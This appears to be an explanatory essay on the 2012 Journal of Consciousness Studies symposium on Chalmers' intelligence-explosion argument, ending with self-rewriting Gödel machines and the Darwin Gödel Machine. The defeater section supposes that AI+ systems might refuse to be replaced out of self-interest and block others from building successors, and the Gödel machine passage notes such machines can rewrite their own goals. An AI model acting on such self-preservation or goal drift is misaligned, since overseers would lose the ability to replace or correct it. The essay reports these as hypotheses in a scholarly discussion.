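# The 2012 Journal of Consciousness Studies symposium on the singularity

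## The target article, the two issues and the 26 commentaries

In 2012 the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, which publishes both philosophers and scientists, devoted two double issues to the possibility that people will build machines more intelligent than themselves, which will build still more intelligent machines, and so on until they far surpass human intelligence. David Chalmers, a philosopher known for his work on consciousness, uses "the singularity" and "the intelligence explosion" interchangeably for this process. The target article, the paper to which the commentaries responded, was his 2010 article in the same journal, which argued that we should expect the process within centuries unless something gets in the way. Twenty-eight authors responded in 26 commentaries, and Chalmers closed the second issue with a reply.

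### Good's argument and Vinge's word

The statistician I. J. Good published the argument in 1965, in "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

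In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, Chalmers (2010) stops quoting there, but Good's sentence goes on to add the condition that the machine is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge kept the condition when he quoted the passage. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he complained that Good had captured the essence of the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Vinge wrote that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

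Vinge also supplied the word "singularity", in an opinion piece in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, which the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity* reproduces in part. He predicted that we would soon create intelligences greater than our own, and that human history would then reach "a kind of singularity", a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. He was worried partly as a novelist, because nobody could extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future across such a gap. He was not quite the first to use the term this way. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about accelerating technology, which seemed to them to be approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge's 1993 essay, and then the inventor Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, put the word into wide circulation.

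By 2010 people were using "singularity" in at least three ways, which Chalmers separates. Loosely, it means technological change so fast that nobody can predict the consequences. Strictly, it means a point at which speed and intelligence go to infinity. The case for this strict sense combines Good's argument with a second one about hardware. Suppose computers double in speed for every two years of design work, and the designers are themselves programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next six months, and the total never exceeds four years however many doublings there are. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and credits the argument to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, who published it in 1985. If each generation is also 10% more intelligent than the last, speed and intelligence both pass every finite level within four years. As Chalmers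 says, this is presumably physically impossible. The speed and intelligence explosions are also logically independent, so either could happen without the other. He reserves "singularity" for the sense in between, Good's chain of machines designing better machines, with or without the faster hardware.

### Why Chalmers took it up

Chalmers had been thinking about the idea for nearly twenty years. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers (2012) recalls coming to it as a graduate student in Douglas Hofstadter's AI laboratory at Indiana University in the early 1990s. He felt that he had thought of it himself, but says that he had probably picked it up from others, and he had certainly met it in the roboticist Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988). In 1996 he defended it on Australian television in a discussion with the AI researchers Rodney Brooks and Douglas Lenat. A year later he found the word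 "singularity" on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an independent writer on AI. He was gripped by the thought that all of human history might converge on a single point, and he admits to some disappointment that this thought became less prominent in later discussions.

An invitation to speak at the 2009 Singularity Summit in New York led David Chalmers to work the idea out properly. He then gave the talk at various universities. The Oxford Martin School's notice for his Oxford lecture of 10 May 2010, *The Singularity* (2010), includes an abstract that already has the three parts of the article: the argument for an intelligence explosion, the strategies for a good outcome, and the question of whether post-singularity systems will be conscious and whether we can be among them.

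Chalmers wrote it up for an academic journal because academics had largely left the subject alone. Good was an eminent scholar, but few of his colleagues paid attention to his 1965 article. The exceptions Chalmers lists are the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson, Moravec, and Hofstadter, who organised symposia on superintelligent machines in 1999 and 2000. Otherwise the discussion took place in internet forums, popular books and workshops run by the Singularity Institute, an independent organisation. Chalmers guessed that the idea's speculative flavour had put academics off. He thought this a shame, because a singularity might end disease and poverty or end the human race.

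Chalmers did not claim that the main themes were new. He wanted to make the discussion more rigorous by presenting speculative theses as conclusions of numbered premises. Anyone who rejects such a thesis then has to say which premise is false, and readers can ask what else they would have to give up by rejecting that premise.

### The argument in its bare form

Chalmers starts with three labels, and the first is stricter than ordinary usage. AI, in the target article, means artificial intelligence of at least human level, that is, at least as intelligent as an average human being. A chess program does not count. AI+ is artificial intelligence greater than that of the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

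1. Unless a defeater intervenes, AI will exist before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, with the same proviso.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, again with that proviso.
4. So, unless a defeater intervenes, AI++ will exist before too long.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. The conclusion's "before too long" is the sum of the three intervals, which he also treats as centuries, a little more loosely. He chose the long timescale because most advocates were talking of decades.

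A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Nuclear war would be one, and so would a decision to stop the research. The definition has to be this narrow because, if a defeater were anything that prevents a singularity, the conclusion would amount to little more than the claim that a singularity will happen unless something prevents it.

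Chalmers calls the three premises, in order, the equivalence, extension and amplification premises. He supports the first with arguments from brain emulation and evolution, the second by pointing to methods that engineers can keep improving, and the third by claiming that more intelligent designers produce proportionately more intelligent designs. The argument also assumes that intelligence can be compared across systems, a simplification he later tries to do without.

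### From a party in Tucson to two double issues

The 59-page target article opened the journal's issue 17 (9–10), but the symposium had begun before it appeared. In his *Introduction* to the first symposium issue, guest editor Uziel Awret (2012) describes talking with Chalmers at one of the "end of consciousness" parties that close the consciousness conference in Tucson, Arizona, where Chalmers had just given his plenary lecture on the singularity. They agreed that the topic would suit a special issue, with commentaries from philosophers, AI researchers, science fiction writers, futurists and biologists, and a reply from Chalmers at the end. Enough invited and submitted pieces came in to fill two issues.

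The first issue, 19 (1–2), was out by 2 March 2012, when lukeprog (2012) posted its contents on the web forum LessWrong in *Journal of Consciousness Studies issue on the Singularity*. The second, 19 (7–8), followed later that year. Each has 13 commentaries. Awret's introduction is a convenient guide to them, but he wrote it before the second issue existed and it contains some mistakes. He places the commentary by Bostrom and Carl Shulman in the first issue, though the contents list from the publisher, Imprint Academic, does not include it. He leaves out Selmer Bringsjord and Eric Steinhart, gives Pamela McCorduck the first name Barbara, and defines AI++ by comparing humans with ants, which makes superintelligence sound much further off than Chalmers' comparison with a mouse does.

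Chalmers sorts the 28 authors by profession. Nine are academic philosophers: Bostrom, Bringsjord, Richard Brown, Joseph Corabi, Barry Dainton, Daniel Dennett, Jesse Prinz, Susan Schneider and Steinhart. Eight are AI researchers: Igor Aleksander, Ben Goertzel, Marcus Hutter, Kurzweil, Drew McDermott, Jürgen Schmidhuber, Murray Shanahan and Roman Yampolskiy. Eight more fields have one representative each:

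- cultural studies: Arkady Plotnitsky
- cybernetics: Francis Heylighen
- economics: Hanson
- mathematics: Burton Voorhees
- neuroscience: Susan Greenfield
- physics: Frank Tipler
- psychiatry: Chris Nunn
- psychology: Susan Blackmore

Damien Broderick and McCorduck are writers, and Shulman was a researcher at the Singularity Institute. Chalmers thanks Hutter, McDermott and Shulman for commenting on a draft of the target article before they responded to it.

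### How the sides divide

In his reply, Chalmers counts about four commentaries as wholehearted endorsements of the claim that a singularity is likely. Another eleven or so lean that way or at least discuss the possibility sympathetically. Three are mildly sceptical, by which he means that they play down the singularity without quite denying that it will happen, and about seven are sceptical outright. He names 25 articles under these headings, leaving out Brown's, which is about consciousness in simulated worlds. He also counts the articles by main topic, and the table cross-tabulates the two counts.

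| Main subject | Advocates | Sympathetic | Mildly sceptical | Outright sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether there will be AI or a singularity (12) | Schmidhuber, Tipler | McCorduck; Shulman and Bostrom | Prinz | Aleksander, Bringsjord, Greenfield, Heylighen, McDermott, Nunn, Plotnitsky |
| How best to negotiate it (3) | – | Goertzel, Yampolskiy | Hanson | – |
| Its character and consequences (3) | Hutter | Shanahan, Voorhees | – | – |
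| Consciousness (3, including Brown) | Kurzweil | – | Dennett | – |
| Personal identity (3) | – | Blackmore, Corabi and Schneider, Dainton | – | – |
| Connections to other fields (2) | – | Broderick, Steinhart | – | – |

Fifteen articles in the symposium lean towards Chalmers and ten lean against him. Among the twelve that are mainly about whether the singularity will happen, four lean towards him and eight against. Someone who expects no singularity has little reason to write about how to manage one, so the overall count can't be read as a poll of expert opinion. The "sympathetic" column is also loose. It includes Steinhart, who writes that, from the standpoint of metaphysics and the philosophy of religion, whether the singularity actually happens in our universe is "not very interesting".

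Chalmers calls his attempt to force opponents to choose by numbering his premises partially successful. Of the seven outright sceptics, he credits three, Bringsjord, McDermott and Plotnitsky, with engaging his arguments in detail. He says the other four express doubts without really taking the arguments on. The three mild sceptics all engage at least a little.

### Science fiction and theology

Broderick, a novelist and critic, had written *The Spike* (1997), which he describes as the first book on the technological singularity. In "Terrible Angels", Broderick (2012) pictures technological progress as a series of S-shaped curves, each steeper than the last and each taking over as its predecessor flattens out. Beyond a certain point he sees no pattern from which to form reasonable expectations, only "opacity". He traces the idea of accelerating change back through science fiction and the magazines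 around it, including an article by G. Harry Stine in *Analog*. Chalmers enjoyed this history but noticed that very few of the stories contain an intelligence explosion. Most only include a greater-than-human intelligence. The closest is John Campbell's "The Last Evolution" (1932), in which humans under attack from aliens design systems that design ever smarter systems, until these can win the war. Chalmers finds less of this recursion than one might expect even in Vinge's fiction.

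Steinhart (2012), in *The Singularity: Beyond Philosophy of Mind*, finds philosophical and religious precursors of the singularity in the Stoics, Hegel, Peirce and the Jesuit palaeontologist Teilhard de Chardin, among others. Chalmers says that very few of these theological works, too, contain a recursive explosion. That seems fair to the older texts, but Steinhart adds the recursion himself. Critics of the design argument for God have long objected that a designer needs a designer in turn. Steinhart accepts the regress and supposes that each god is less divine than the one it designed, so the series goes back to some least god. Starting from that god, each god designs a better successor, as Good's machines do, and a better universe to go with it. There is no greatest god, just as there is no greatest number, so he calls the theory atheistic. He also treats uploading, the transfer of a person's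 brain processes to a computer, as a secular model of bodily resurrection.

### The book

*The Singularity* (Awret, 2016) combines the two special issues in one Imprint Academic volume, with the target article at the front and Chalmers' response at the end. The bookseller's description mentions Dennett, Goertzel and Tipler from the first issue and Bostrom and Kurzweil from the second, "among many others", but doesn't list all 26 commentaries, so the journal is the safer place to look for a particular one. Two of the commentators also reprinted Chalmers. Broderick and his co-editor Russell Blackford included the part on uploading in their collection *Intelligence Unbound* as *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014), and Schneider included the target article in the 2016 edition of her anthology *Science Fiction and Philosophy*.

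## Chalmers' argument for superintelligence within centuries

The shortest form of the argument has two premises: there will be AI+, and if there is AI+, there will be AI++. Good's argument covers the move from AI+ to AI++ but gives no reason to expect AI+, so Chalmers breaks the route to AI+ into two steps, from us to human-level AI and from human-level AI to AI+. These two steps and the move to AI++ correspond to his equivalence, extension and amplification premises. He argues for each on different grounds, so a reader can accept one and doubt the next. For example, someone might expect people to build a machine as clever as the average person but doubt that anybody will get much further.

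### Capacities and defeaters

The premises are predictions, but almost everything Chalmers offers in support of them concerns what people or machines will be *able* to do. He moves from "can" to "will" by adding the condition "absent defeaters" and assuming, in a footnote, that whoever has the capacity to do something will do it, given enough motivation and reasonably favourable circumstances. Defeaters can be motivational (a lack of motivation, or a motivation to do the opposite) or situational (a bad circumstance, such as a disaster). On this assumption, a system that can create a more intelligent system will do so if neither kind of defeater is present.

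The phrase "absent defeaters" is easy to misread. In 2009 the blog Rationally Speaking published an unimpressed report of a talk in which Chalmers presented the same three premises. The blogger took the phrase to mean absent anything that might get in the way, a reading that the article's narrow definition rules out. He also complained that Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++, all of which the article defines. Under the narrow definition, if people simply can't build human-level AI, their inability is not a defeater, and the equivalence premise is false.

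The line between lacking a capacity and being prevented from using it is not always clear, and Chalmers admits that resource limits could fall on either side. Suppose a machine knows how to design a smarter successor but nobody can generate enough electricity to run one. The argument survives if we say that the machine had the capacity but circumstances prevented its use, and fails if we say that it never had the capacity. Chalmers thinks this matters little for his purposes, but it does affect who counts as an opponent, because someone who expects the process to stall for lack of energy agrees with him on the first reading and disagrees on the second.

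Chalmers' time limits are much looser than those of earlier forecasters. Good had predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, Vinge greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, Yudkowsky a singularity by 2021, and Kurzweil human-level AI by 2030. Chalmers regards "within centuries" as conservative but still close enough to be interesting. For the two later steps, he thinks "within years" would not be unreasonable and notes that some people would say days, but he settles for decades.

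### Emulation and evolution

Chalmers' main argument for the equivalence premise starts from the brain:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, we will have the capacity to emulate it.
3. If we emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Chalmers defines a machine as a complex system of parts that obey laws and interact in law-governed ways. Every other organ seems to be one, and he sees no reason why the brain should be an exception. He defines emulation as a simulation of the brain's internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. He gives two reasons to think we will be able to do this. First, we can in principle simulate physical processes at the smallest scale as closely as we like, and therefore any machine made of them. Second, scientists keep getting better at understanding and simulating biological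 machines, with no obvious limit. The first reason doesn't indicate when this will happen, so "before long" depends entirely on scientists continuing to improve.

John Searle and Ned Block had both argued that even a perfect emulation of a brain might have no mind and no intelligence, which would undermine the step from emulation to AI. Chalmers thinks they are wrong, but he avoids the dispute by stipulating that intelligence, for the purposes of his argument, is entirely a matter of behaviour and dispositions to behave, where behaviour means a system's physical outputs. Because an emulation reproduces human behaviour by definition, it then counts as AI almost by definition. The conclusion therefore leaves open whether a superintelligence would understand or feel anything. Chalmers accepts this because a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world either way. *Could a Large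 Language Model be Conscious?* (Chalmers 2023) keeps the same division, taking intelligence to be roughly "the capacity for sophisticated goal-directed behavior" and separating it from consciousness, which is subjective experience.

Other critics had denied that a machine could match human behaviour. J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem, a result about what formal systems cannot prove, that people are more sophisticated than any machine. Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose argued that no computational machine could emulate human thought. Chalmers replies that an AI needn't be a computer. Penrose believes that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can capture, but he agrees that these are mechanical, so we could build artificial systems that use them. Dreyfus similarly rejects only the idea that the brain follows symbolic rules, which leaves room for networks of simple connected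 units. Chalmers' reply seems right about whether AI is possible, but it makes his timescale harder to defend. If Penrose were correct, engineers would first have to find the quantum processes and learn to build with them, and the only reason to expect this within centuries is the general progress of science.

The objection Chalmers takes most seriously is that the brain is not wholly mechanical. On a strong form of dualism, consciousness is nonphysical and affects the brain, and we might be unable to emulate or create it. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness but sees little evidence for this one, though he doesn't consider the matter entirely settled.

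His other argument for the equivalence premise is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without any intelligence or foresight. We have both, so we should be able to do it much faster. A critic could answer that evolution had supernatural help, needed a history too complex for us to repeat, or was extraordinarily lucky. Chalmers responds by specifying in the premise that evolution produced intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously". This makes it easier to infer that we can do the same, and a critic who believes in miracles or enormous luck must then deny the premise about evolution. He claims only that the argument makes an initial case. In his reply, he relies mainly on emulation and gives this argument a secondary role.

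Neither argument shows which kind of AI will come first. Emulation and artificial evolution, in which programs vary and the best survive, are two possibilities. Chalmers adds machine learning, where a learning algorithm reaches human level through exposure to the right environment, and direct programming, where people write the whole program. He doubts that direct programming will succeed. He also concedes that every method so far has led to optimistic predictions and then disappointment. Many of the predictions were not obviously unreasonable when people made them, so he thinks their failure should lower our confidence.

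### Past the human level

In support of the extension premise, Chalmers observes that any computer product is soon obsolete, and he expects the same of the first human-level AI. He then goes beyond this analogy by defining an extendible method as one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. If people produce AI by an extendible method, they will soon be able to extend it, and extending it will produce AI+. These two steps follow more or less from the definition, so Chalmers mainly needs to show that AI will come from an extendible method.

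Biological reproduction, our current method of producing human-level intelligence, is not extendible, meaning that it can't easily be improved to produce greater intelligence. Chalmers points out that better sex does not give us genius babies. Genetic engineering might change that some day, but it would be a new technology rather than more of the old method.

Brain emulation isn't clearly extendible either. Making an accurate emulation of someone's brain more accurate only copies the same intelligence more faithfully. This leaves a gap in the argument, because Chalmers relies most on emulation to reach human-level AI, and emulation doesn't by itself lead any further. He argues that it would help people find a method that does. They could run emulated brains on faster hardware or in large groups, modify them to make them cleverer, or use them to learn how thinking works. He also argues that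 if AI is possible at all, it should be possible to produce it by learning or evolution, and that people can improve learning or evolutionary algorithms once they have them.

That last claim is about what is possible, while the extension premise is about what happens within decades. If emulation comes first, the "soon after" depends on how much a laboratory of emulated researchers would speed up research. Chalmers' case is easier if machine learning comes first, because the developers would already have an algorithm to improve and could train it for longer.

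The argument also needs only a fairly small step from AI to AI+. AI matches an average person and AI+ exceeds the cleverest, so a method has to extend only across the range of human ability and a little beyond. Chalmers stresses in his reply that a small, finite amount of extendibility is enough. An opponent would have to say that we are already about as intelligent as anything can be, that no easy path leads upward from systems like us, or that our ability to create intelligence stops exactly at our own level. Chalmers finds none of these very plausible, though he says we should keep the possibility in mind.

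Chalmers mentions one route that skips human-level AI. We might enhance our brains with drugs, surgery, genetic changes, education or implants, or surround them with technology so sophisticated that brain and environment together think better than any brain alone. Since an enhanced person is still a person, this could raise the human level instead of surpassing it, so Chalmers fixes the baseline at current human standards and counts any mind with nonbiological parts as artificial. He expects enhancement to be at best the first stage of an intelligence explosion, because a biological core limits speed and perhaps thought.

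### The induction from AI+ to AI++

Chalmers turns Good's reasoning into a mathematical induction, a proof that shows that a chain starts and that every link leads to the next. Let AI₁ be the first AI+, and let AI₀ be its creator, human or artificial. Let δ be the difference in intelligence between them. One system is *significantly* more intelligent than another if the difference is at least δ. After that, AIₙ₊₁ is always a system that AIₙ creates and that is significantly more intelligent than AIₙ. The argument then goes:

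1. If there is AI+, there is an AI₁.
2. Whenever there is an AIₙ, there will be an AIₙ₊₁, absent defeaters.
3. If there is an AIₙ for every n, there will be AI++.
4. So, if there is AI+, there will be AI++, absent defeaters.

The opening premise is true by definition. Chalmers derives the next one from three claims:

- (a) AIₙ is the creation of AIₙ₋₁ and is more intelligent than it.
- (b) Absent defeaters, AIₙ will use its capacity to create intelligent systems.
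- (c) If AIₙ is significantly more intelligent than AIₙ₋₁, it can create a system significantly more intelligent than any that AIₙ₋₁ can create.

Claims (a) and (b) only unpack definitions, so the argument depends on claim (c), which could be false. Suppose people build AI₁, which is δ better than us. By (c), AI₁ can build a machine that is δ better than the best machine people could ever build. Since people could build AI₁, the new machine exceeds AI₁ by at least δ and therefore qualifies as AI₂. The same reasoning applies to AI₂ and every machine after it.

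Good's own version doesn't guarantee this much, because it requires only that each machine design a better one. The improvements could shrink, and intelligence could then level off. Chalmers rules this out by requiring every improvement to be at least δ. He calls (c) the proportionality thesis, the claim that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He thinks the most promising way to oppose the argument is to deny this thesis, perhaps by appealing to diminishing returns.

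Chalmers narrows the claim to make it easier to defend. It only needs to hold for some type of machine that people can build at the AI+ level and that can always produce more of its own type. It also doesn't need to hold for every step size or indefinitely. A hundred steps of size δ, for example, would do if they are enough to reach superintelligence.

The number of steps this takes depends on the scale. If δ is a ratio and superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence, improvements of 10% per generation get there in 49 generations. But on a logarithmic scale, the same machines' rise from 100 to 10,000 becomes a rise from 2 to 4, which does not look like an explosion. Chalmers recognises that rescaling can nearly always make the argument fail, so he restricts it to measures that fit our intuitions well enough for the conclusion to really mean AI far beyond human intelligence.

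The process doesn't have to start with humans. A machine well below human level could start it by improving itself or designing better successors, and the process would then pass through AI and AI+. Chalmers mentions Schmidhuber's "Gödel machines" as a theoretical example, though nobody had implemented them. Humans remain his clearest case of a system that can start the process.

### How fast the steps would come

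The induction leaves open how long each generation takes. To get "soon after", Chalmers adds that AI+ systems will run on much faster hardware than brains, so they should take the later steps much more quickly than we took the first. The extreme version is the speed explosion, in which each design cycle takes half as long as the one before and the total never exceeds four years. The table shows this generation by generation, including the 10% gain in intelligence.

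| Generation | Length of the cycle | Years elapsed | Speed (start = 1) | Intelligence (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 2 | 2 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 1 year | 3 | 4 | 1.21 |
| 3 | 6 months | 3.5 | 8 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 3 months | 3.75 | 16 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 34 hours | 3.996 | 1,024 | 2.6 |
| 49 | 0.2 microseconds | just under 4 | 560 trillion | 107 |

After ten generations, when the four years are nearly over, intelligence is still less than three times its starting level. It reaches a hundred times that level in the final microsecond. Chalmers claims only that speed and intelligence might approach the limits set by physics, which are probably far above the human level.

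But an explosion doesn't need anything so extreme. Suppose that every generation also needs a month to manufacture its chips, however fast its designers think, and that hardware stops improving after twenty doublings. By then a two-year design job takes about a minute of thinking. Forty-nine generations would take about eight years, slightly more than half of it spent waiting for chips. Hardware can therefore stop improving quite early without delaying the explosion much. But the argument does depend on the 10% gain in intelligence per generation. If those gains shrink, faster hardware only makes them level off sooner. Even then, Chalmers thinks that a modest gain in intelligence with a large gain in speed would have some of the effects of an explosion.

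He notes in passing that Solomonoff also considered a "population explosion", in which the number of artificial researchers grows rapidly too.

### Doing without intelligence

The argument so far assumes that intelligence is a single quantity, measurable in people and machines alike. Many psychologists believe in a general intelligence that underlies performance on many tasks. Others think it is a statistical artefact, or doubt that a measure that works for people would also work for machines. Chalmers therefore rebuilds the argument from specific abilities, which he calls cognitive capacities.

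Chalmers needs two capacities, G and H. G is self-amplifying, meaning that a system with more of it is at least proportionately better at creating systems with it. H is a capacity we care about that correlates with G. In his example, G is programming ability and H is some specific reasoning ability. It is plausible that we can write a program that programs better than we do, and that a better programmer can write a still better one. If programming ability also correlates with reasoning ability, both should explode, absent defeaters, and the argument does not require a definition of intelligence.

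The formal version rests on one more quantity, G′, which is the highest level of G that a system can create in another system. G is self-amplifying, starting from us, if two conditions hold:

- G′(us) > G(us), so that we can create something with more G than we have.
- Whenever system *a* has more G than system *b*, G′(*a*)/G′(*b*) ≥ G(*a*)/G(*b*), at least among the systems that descend from us.

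Suppose, with invented numbers, that our programming ability is 100 and the best programmer we can create has 110. That is 1.1 times our ability, so the best programmer it can create has at least 1.1 times 110, or 121. That one can create a programmer with at least 133, and so on without limit. The inequality is the proportionality thesis applied to programming instead of intelligence. Chalmers therefore no longer assumes that intelligence is a single thing, but he still needs an ability for which each increase leads to at least a proportional increase in the next generation. The first comparison is between us and our own creation, so the inequality has to hold for people as well as machines.

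The link between G and H can be much weaker. Chalmers requires only that for any level of H, some level of G guarantees it. If a hundredfold improvement in reasoning required a thousandfold improvement in programming, it would take 73 generations instead of 49, with programming improving 10% per generation. A capacity with a ceiling still can't explode. In noughts and crosses, for example, no system can improve on perfect play, however good it is at programming.

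This version matters because we care about specific capacities. Chalmers lists the capacities to do science, do philosophy, create weapons, take over the world, bring about peace and be happy. Most of these aren't self-amplifying, so they will explode only if they are tied to something that is. He finds this more plausible for science than for happiness. But happiness could explode even if the designer isn't happy, provided it is good at designing happy systems, perhaps as a sideline to its main line of successors, and chooses to do so. He also allows that the connections may hold only within one type of system, or that G and H may amplify themselves only in combination.

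### What could prevent it

Chalmers sums up the analysis as "self-amplification plus correlation plus manifestation", where manifestation means that the systems actually use their capacities. He groups the obstacles by which of the three parts they could cause to fail.

| Kind of obstacle | How it would stop the explosion | Chalmers' view |
|---|---|---|
| Structural: limits | Human intelligence is already near the maximum | It would be surprising if evolution had just reached the limit |
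| Structural: no take-off | Higher intelligence is possible, but we can't create it | The arguments for AI and AI+ suggest that we can |
| Structural: diminishing returns | Each generation improves on the last by less and less | Perhaps the most serious structural obstacle |
| Correlation | Programming explodes, say, but science and diplomacy don't | An open question, but enough capacities will probably go along |
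| Manifestation: situational defeaters | War, accident or lack of resources intervenes | Can't exclude disasters; energy will probably last for many generations |
| Manifestation: motivational defeaters | People or machines choose not to continue, or stop others | The likeliest defeaters |

He expects any failure to come mainly from the last row. As the event draws closer, most people may not want to create AI or AI+, and governments may try to prevent it by legal, financial or military means. The AI+ systems may also refuse to create successors, either because people designed them to refuse or because they are clever enough to see that being replaced is not in their interest. They may also be able to stop anyone else from creating successors.

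Chalmers doubts that humans could prevent superintelligence indefinitely. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, they agreed that the United States government would probably not try to stop the research, because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to develop the technology first. He also considers the argument that a single AI+ with a strong desire to create greater AI+ would make an intelligence explosion inevitable. He thinks this may be right if that system is the first AI+, but earlier AI+ systems might be able to control it.

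Chalmers concludes that we and our machines will have the capacity to produce superintelligence, and that we will produce it unless we are stopped or decide not to. He says it is far from obvious that there will be such defeaters, but he puts no probability on them, so his argument doesn't establish how likely superintelligence is. Someone who expects a permanent worldwide ban can accept every premise without expecting superintelligence.

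### When human-level AI might arrive

Chalmers gave rough dates for the equivalence premise. In 2010 he wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, or before about 2040, but he put the probability of its arrival before 2100 at somewhere over one half. He distrusted forecasts that extrapolated from hardware, because he thought software was the bigger bottleneck and no one had come close to finding the right algorithms. He also believed most neuroscientists considered Kurzweil's dates for brain emulation too optimistic.

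By 2023 Chalmers saw the generality of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, as impressive but not yet at the level of human intelligence. His clearest later statement about timing comes from a podcast interview with the broadcaster Chris Hayes. *Are you a 'PHILOSOPHICAL ZOMBIE'?* (2026), posted in June, contains a lightly edited transcript. Chalmers recalled that as a student he would have said that human-level AI might not happen for a hundred years, roughly in line with his 2010 estimate. He said that progress over the past fifteen years had been much faster than he and many others expected, and that people were now seriously asking whether human-level AI could happen in the next five. He gave no date or probability of his own.

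In the interview, Chalmers told Hayes that the basic design of the image-recognition system that set off the current boom in 2012 had been around for some time, and that the big difference was computing power. That fits badly with the view in his 2010 article that the right algorithms were still a long way off and that hardware was a poor guide, although he didn't draw the contrast himself. He also said that existing systems are already at least as good as an average person at many things, including mathematics, coding, writing and even philosophy. In 2010 he defined AI as a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and he measured intelligence by behaviour. By that standard he seems to think we are close, fourteen years before the date when AI would no longer have surprised him. But he still treated a fully human-level system as something in the future, and he noted that an expert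 judge given two hours could tell current systems from people.

Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026) reports a January discussion between the heads of two leading companies that are trying to build human-level AI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic maintained that systems working at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields could arrive in 2026 or 2027, because AI is speeding up its own development as it gets better at coding and research. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gave a 50% chance of human-level cognitive abilities by the end of the decade, and expected the natural sciences to be harder than coding or mathematics. Even Hassabis' more cautious estimate is much earlier than that of Chalmers, who would have been surprised to see human-level AI by 2040.

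80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) reviewed the year's evidence on when artificial general intelligence will arrive and found that it had not clearly settled the debate between optimists and sceptics. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, said in an interview (Wiblin 2026) that it could easily be more than a decade away. Ord also thinks that AI systems improving themselves probably won't set off an intelligence explosion. This is a doubt about the amplification premise, so it doesn't depend on when human-level AI arrives.

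## The commentators who expected an intelligence explosion

Jürgen Schmidhuber, unlike Ord, thought in 2012 that self-improving AI was close to setting off an intelligence explosion. The other three wholehearted advocates were Kurzweil, Tipler and Hutter. Kurzweil wrote mainly about consciousness, while Schmidhuber and Tipler gave different arguments for the explosion. Hutter accepted most of Chalmers' argument and asked what an explosion would look like to people inside and outside it. Shanahan and Voorhees were sympathetic but not committed, and asked what kinds of mind an explosion might produce.

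### Schmidhuber's self-rewriting machines

According to Chalmers, Schmidhuber's "Philosophers and Futurists, Catch Up!" urged people to stop discussing the singularity so abstractly because AI research had nearly reached it. Schmidhuber's main evidence was the Gödel machine, which he invented and first described in 2003.

A Gödel machine is a program that can rewrite any part of itself. It starts with ordinary problem-solving software and a formal description of its code, its hardware and its goal, which is a quantity to maximise. While it works on problems, it also searches for a proof that changing its code in some way would yield more of that quantity than leaving the code alone and searching further. If it finds one, it makes the change. It can change the part that searches for proofs as well, so it can get better at finding improvements. It can also rewrite its goals, which matters for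 whether machines would keep the values we gave them.

If the formal description is accurate, every change is an improvement. But nothing guarantees that the machine will find a proof in a reasonable time, or that the improvements will be large. Chalmers' induction needs each generation to beat the last by at least δ, so a Gödel machine could keep making smaller and smaller proven improvements forever without an intelligence explosion.

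Chalmers said he lacked the expertise to judge the theory of Gödel machines. But experience had taught him to be cautious when AI researchers make bold claims for their own frameworks, and he was concerned that implementation lagged so far behind the theory. He asked for evidence that anyone could build a version capable of starting a full intelligence explosion within the next century.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, kept the self-rewriting but dropped the proofs. They consider it impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI system will help. A new tool for running tests, for example, may help a coding program in one setting and hinder it in another. So their system makes a change and then tests the result.

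The system begins with a single coding agent, a program that gives a software problem to a large language model and lets the model run commands and edit files. An archive holds this agent and its descendants. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks an agent from the archive, and that agent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The system tests the new agent on coding problems and archives it if it can still edit code. Agents with high scores and few descendants are the most likely to be picked, but every agent in the archive has some chance. This matters because a change that lowers the score can still lead to a better agent later. Two ancestors of the best agent on SWE-bench, a set of repair tasks from real software projects, scored worse than their parents.

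The agents made mundane improvements. They learned to replace a particular piece of text in a file instead of the whole file, and to try a problem several times and have a second model choose the best attempt. The table shows how many problems the original and the best evolved agents solved. Polyglot is a set of coding exercises in several programming languages.

| Test | Original agent | Best evolved agent |
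|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench, with a newer model (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) swapped in | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, with a different company's model (o3-mini) swapped in | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, using the agent evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, using the agent evolved on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

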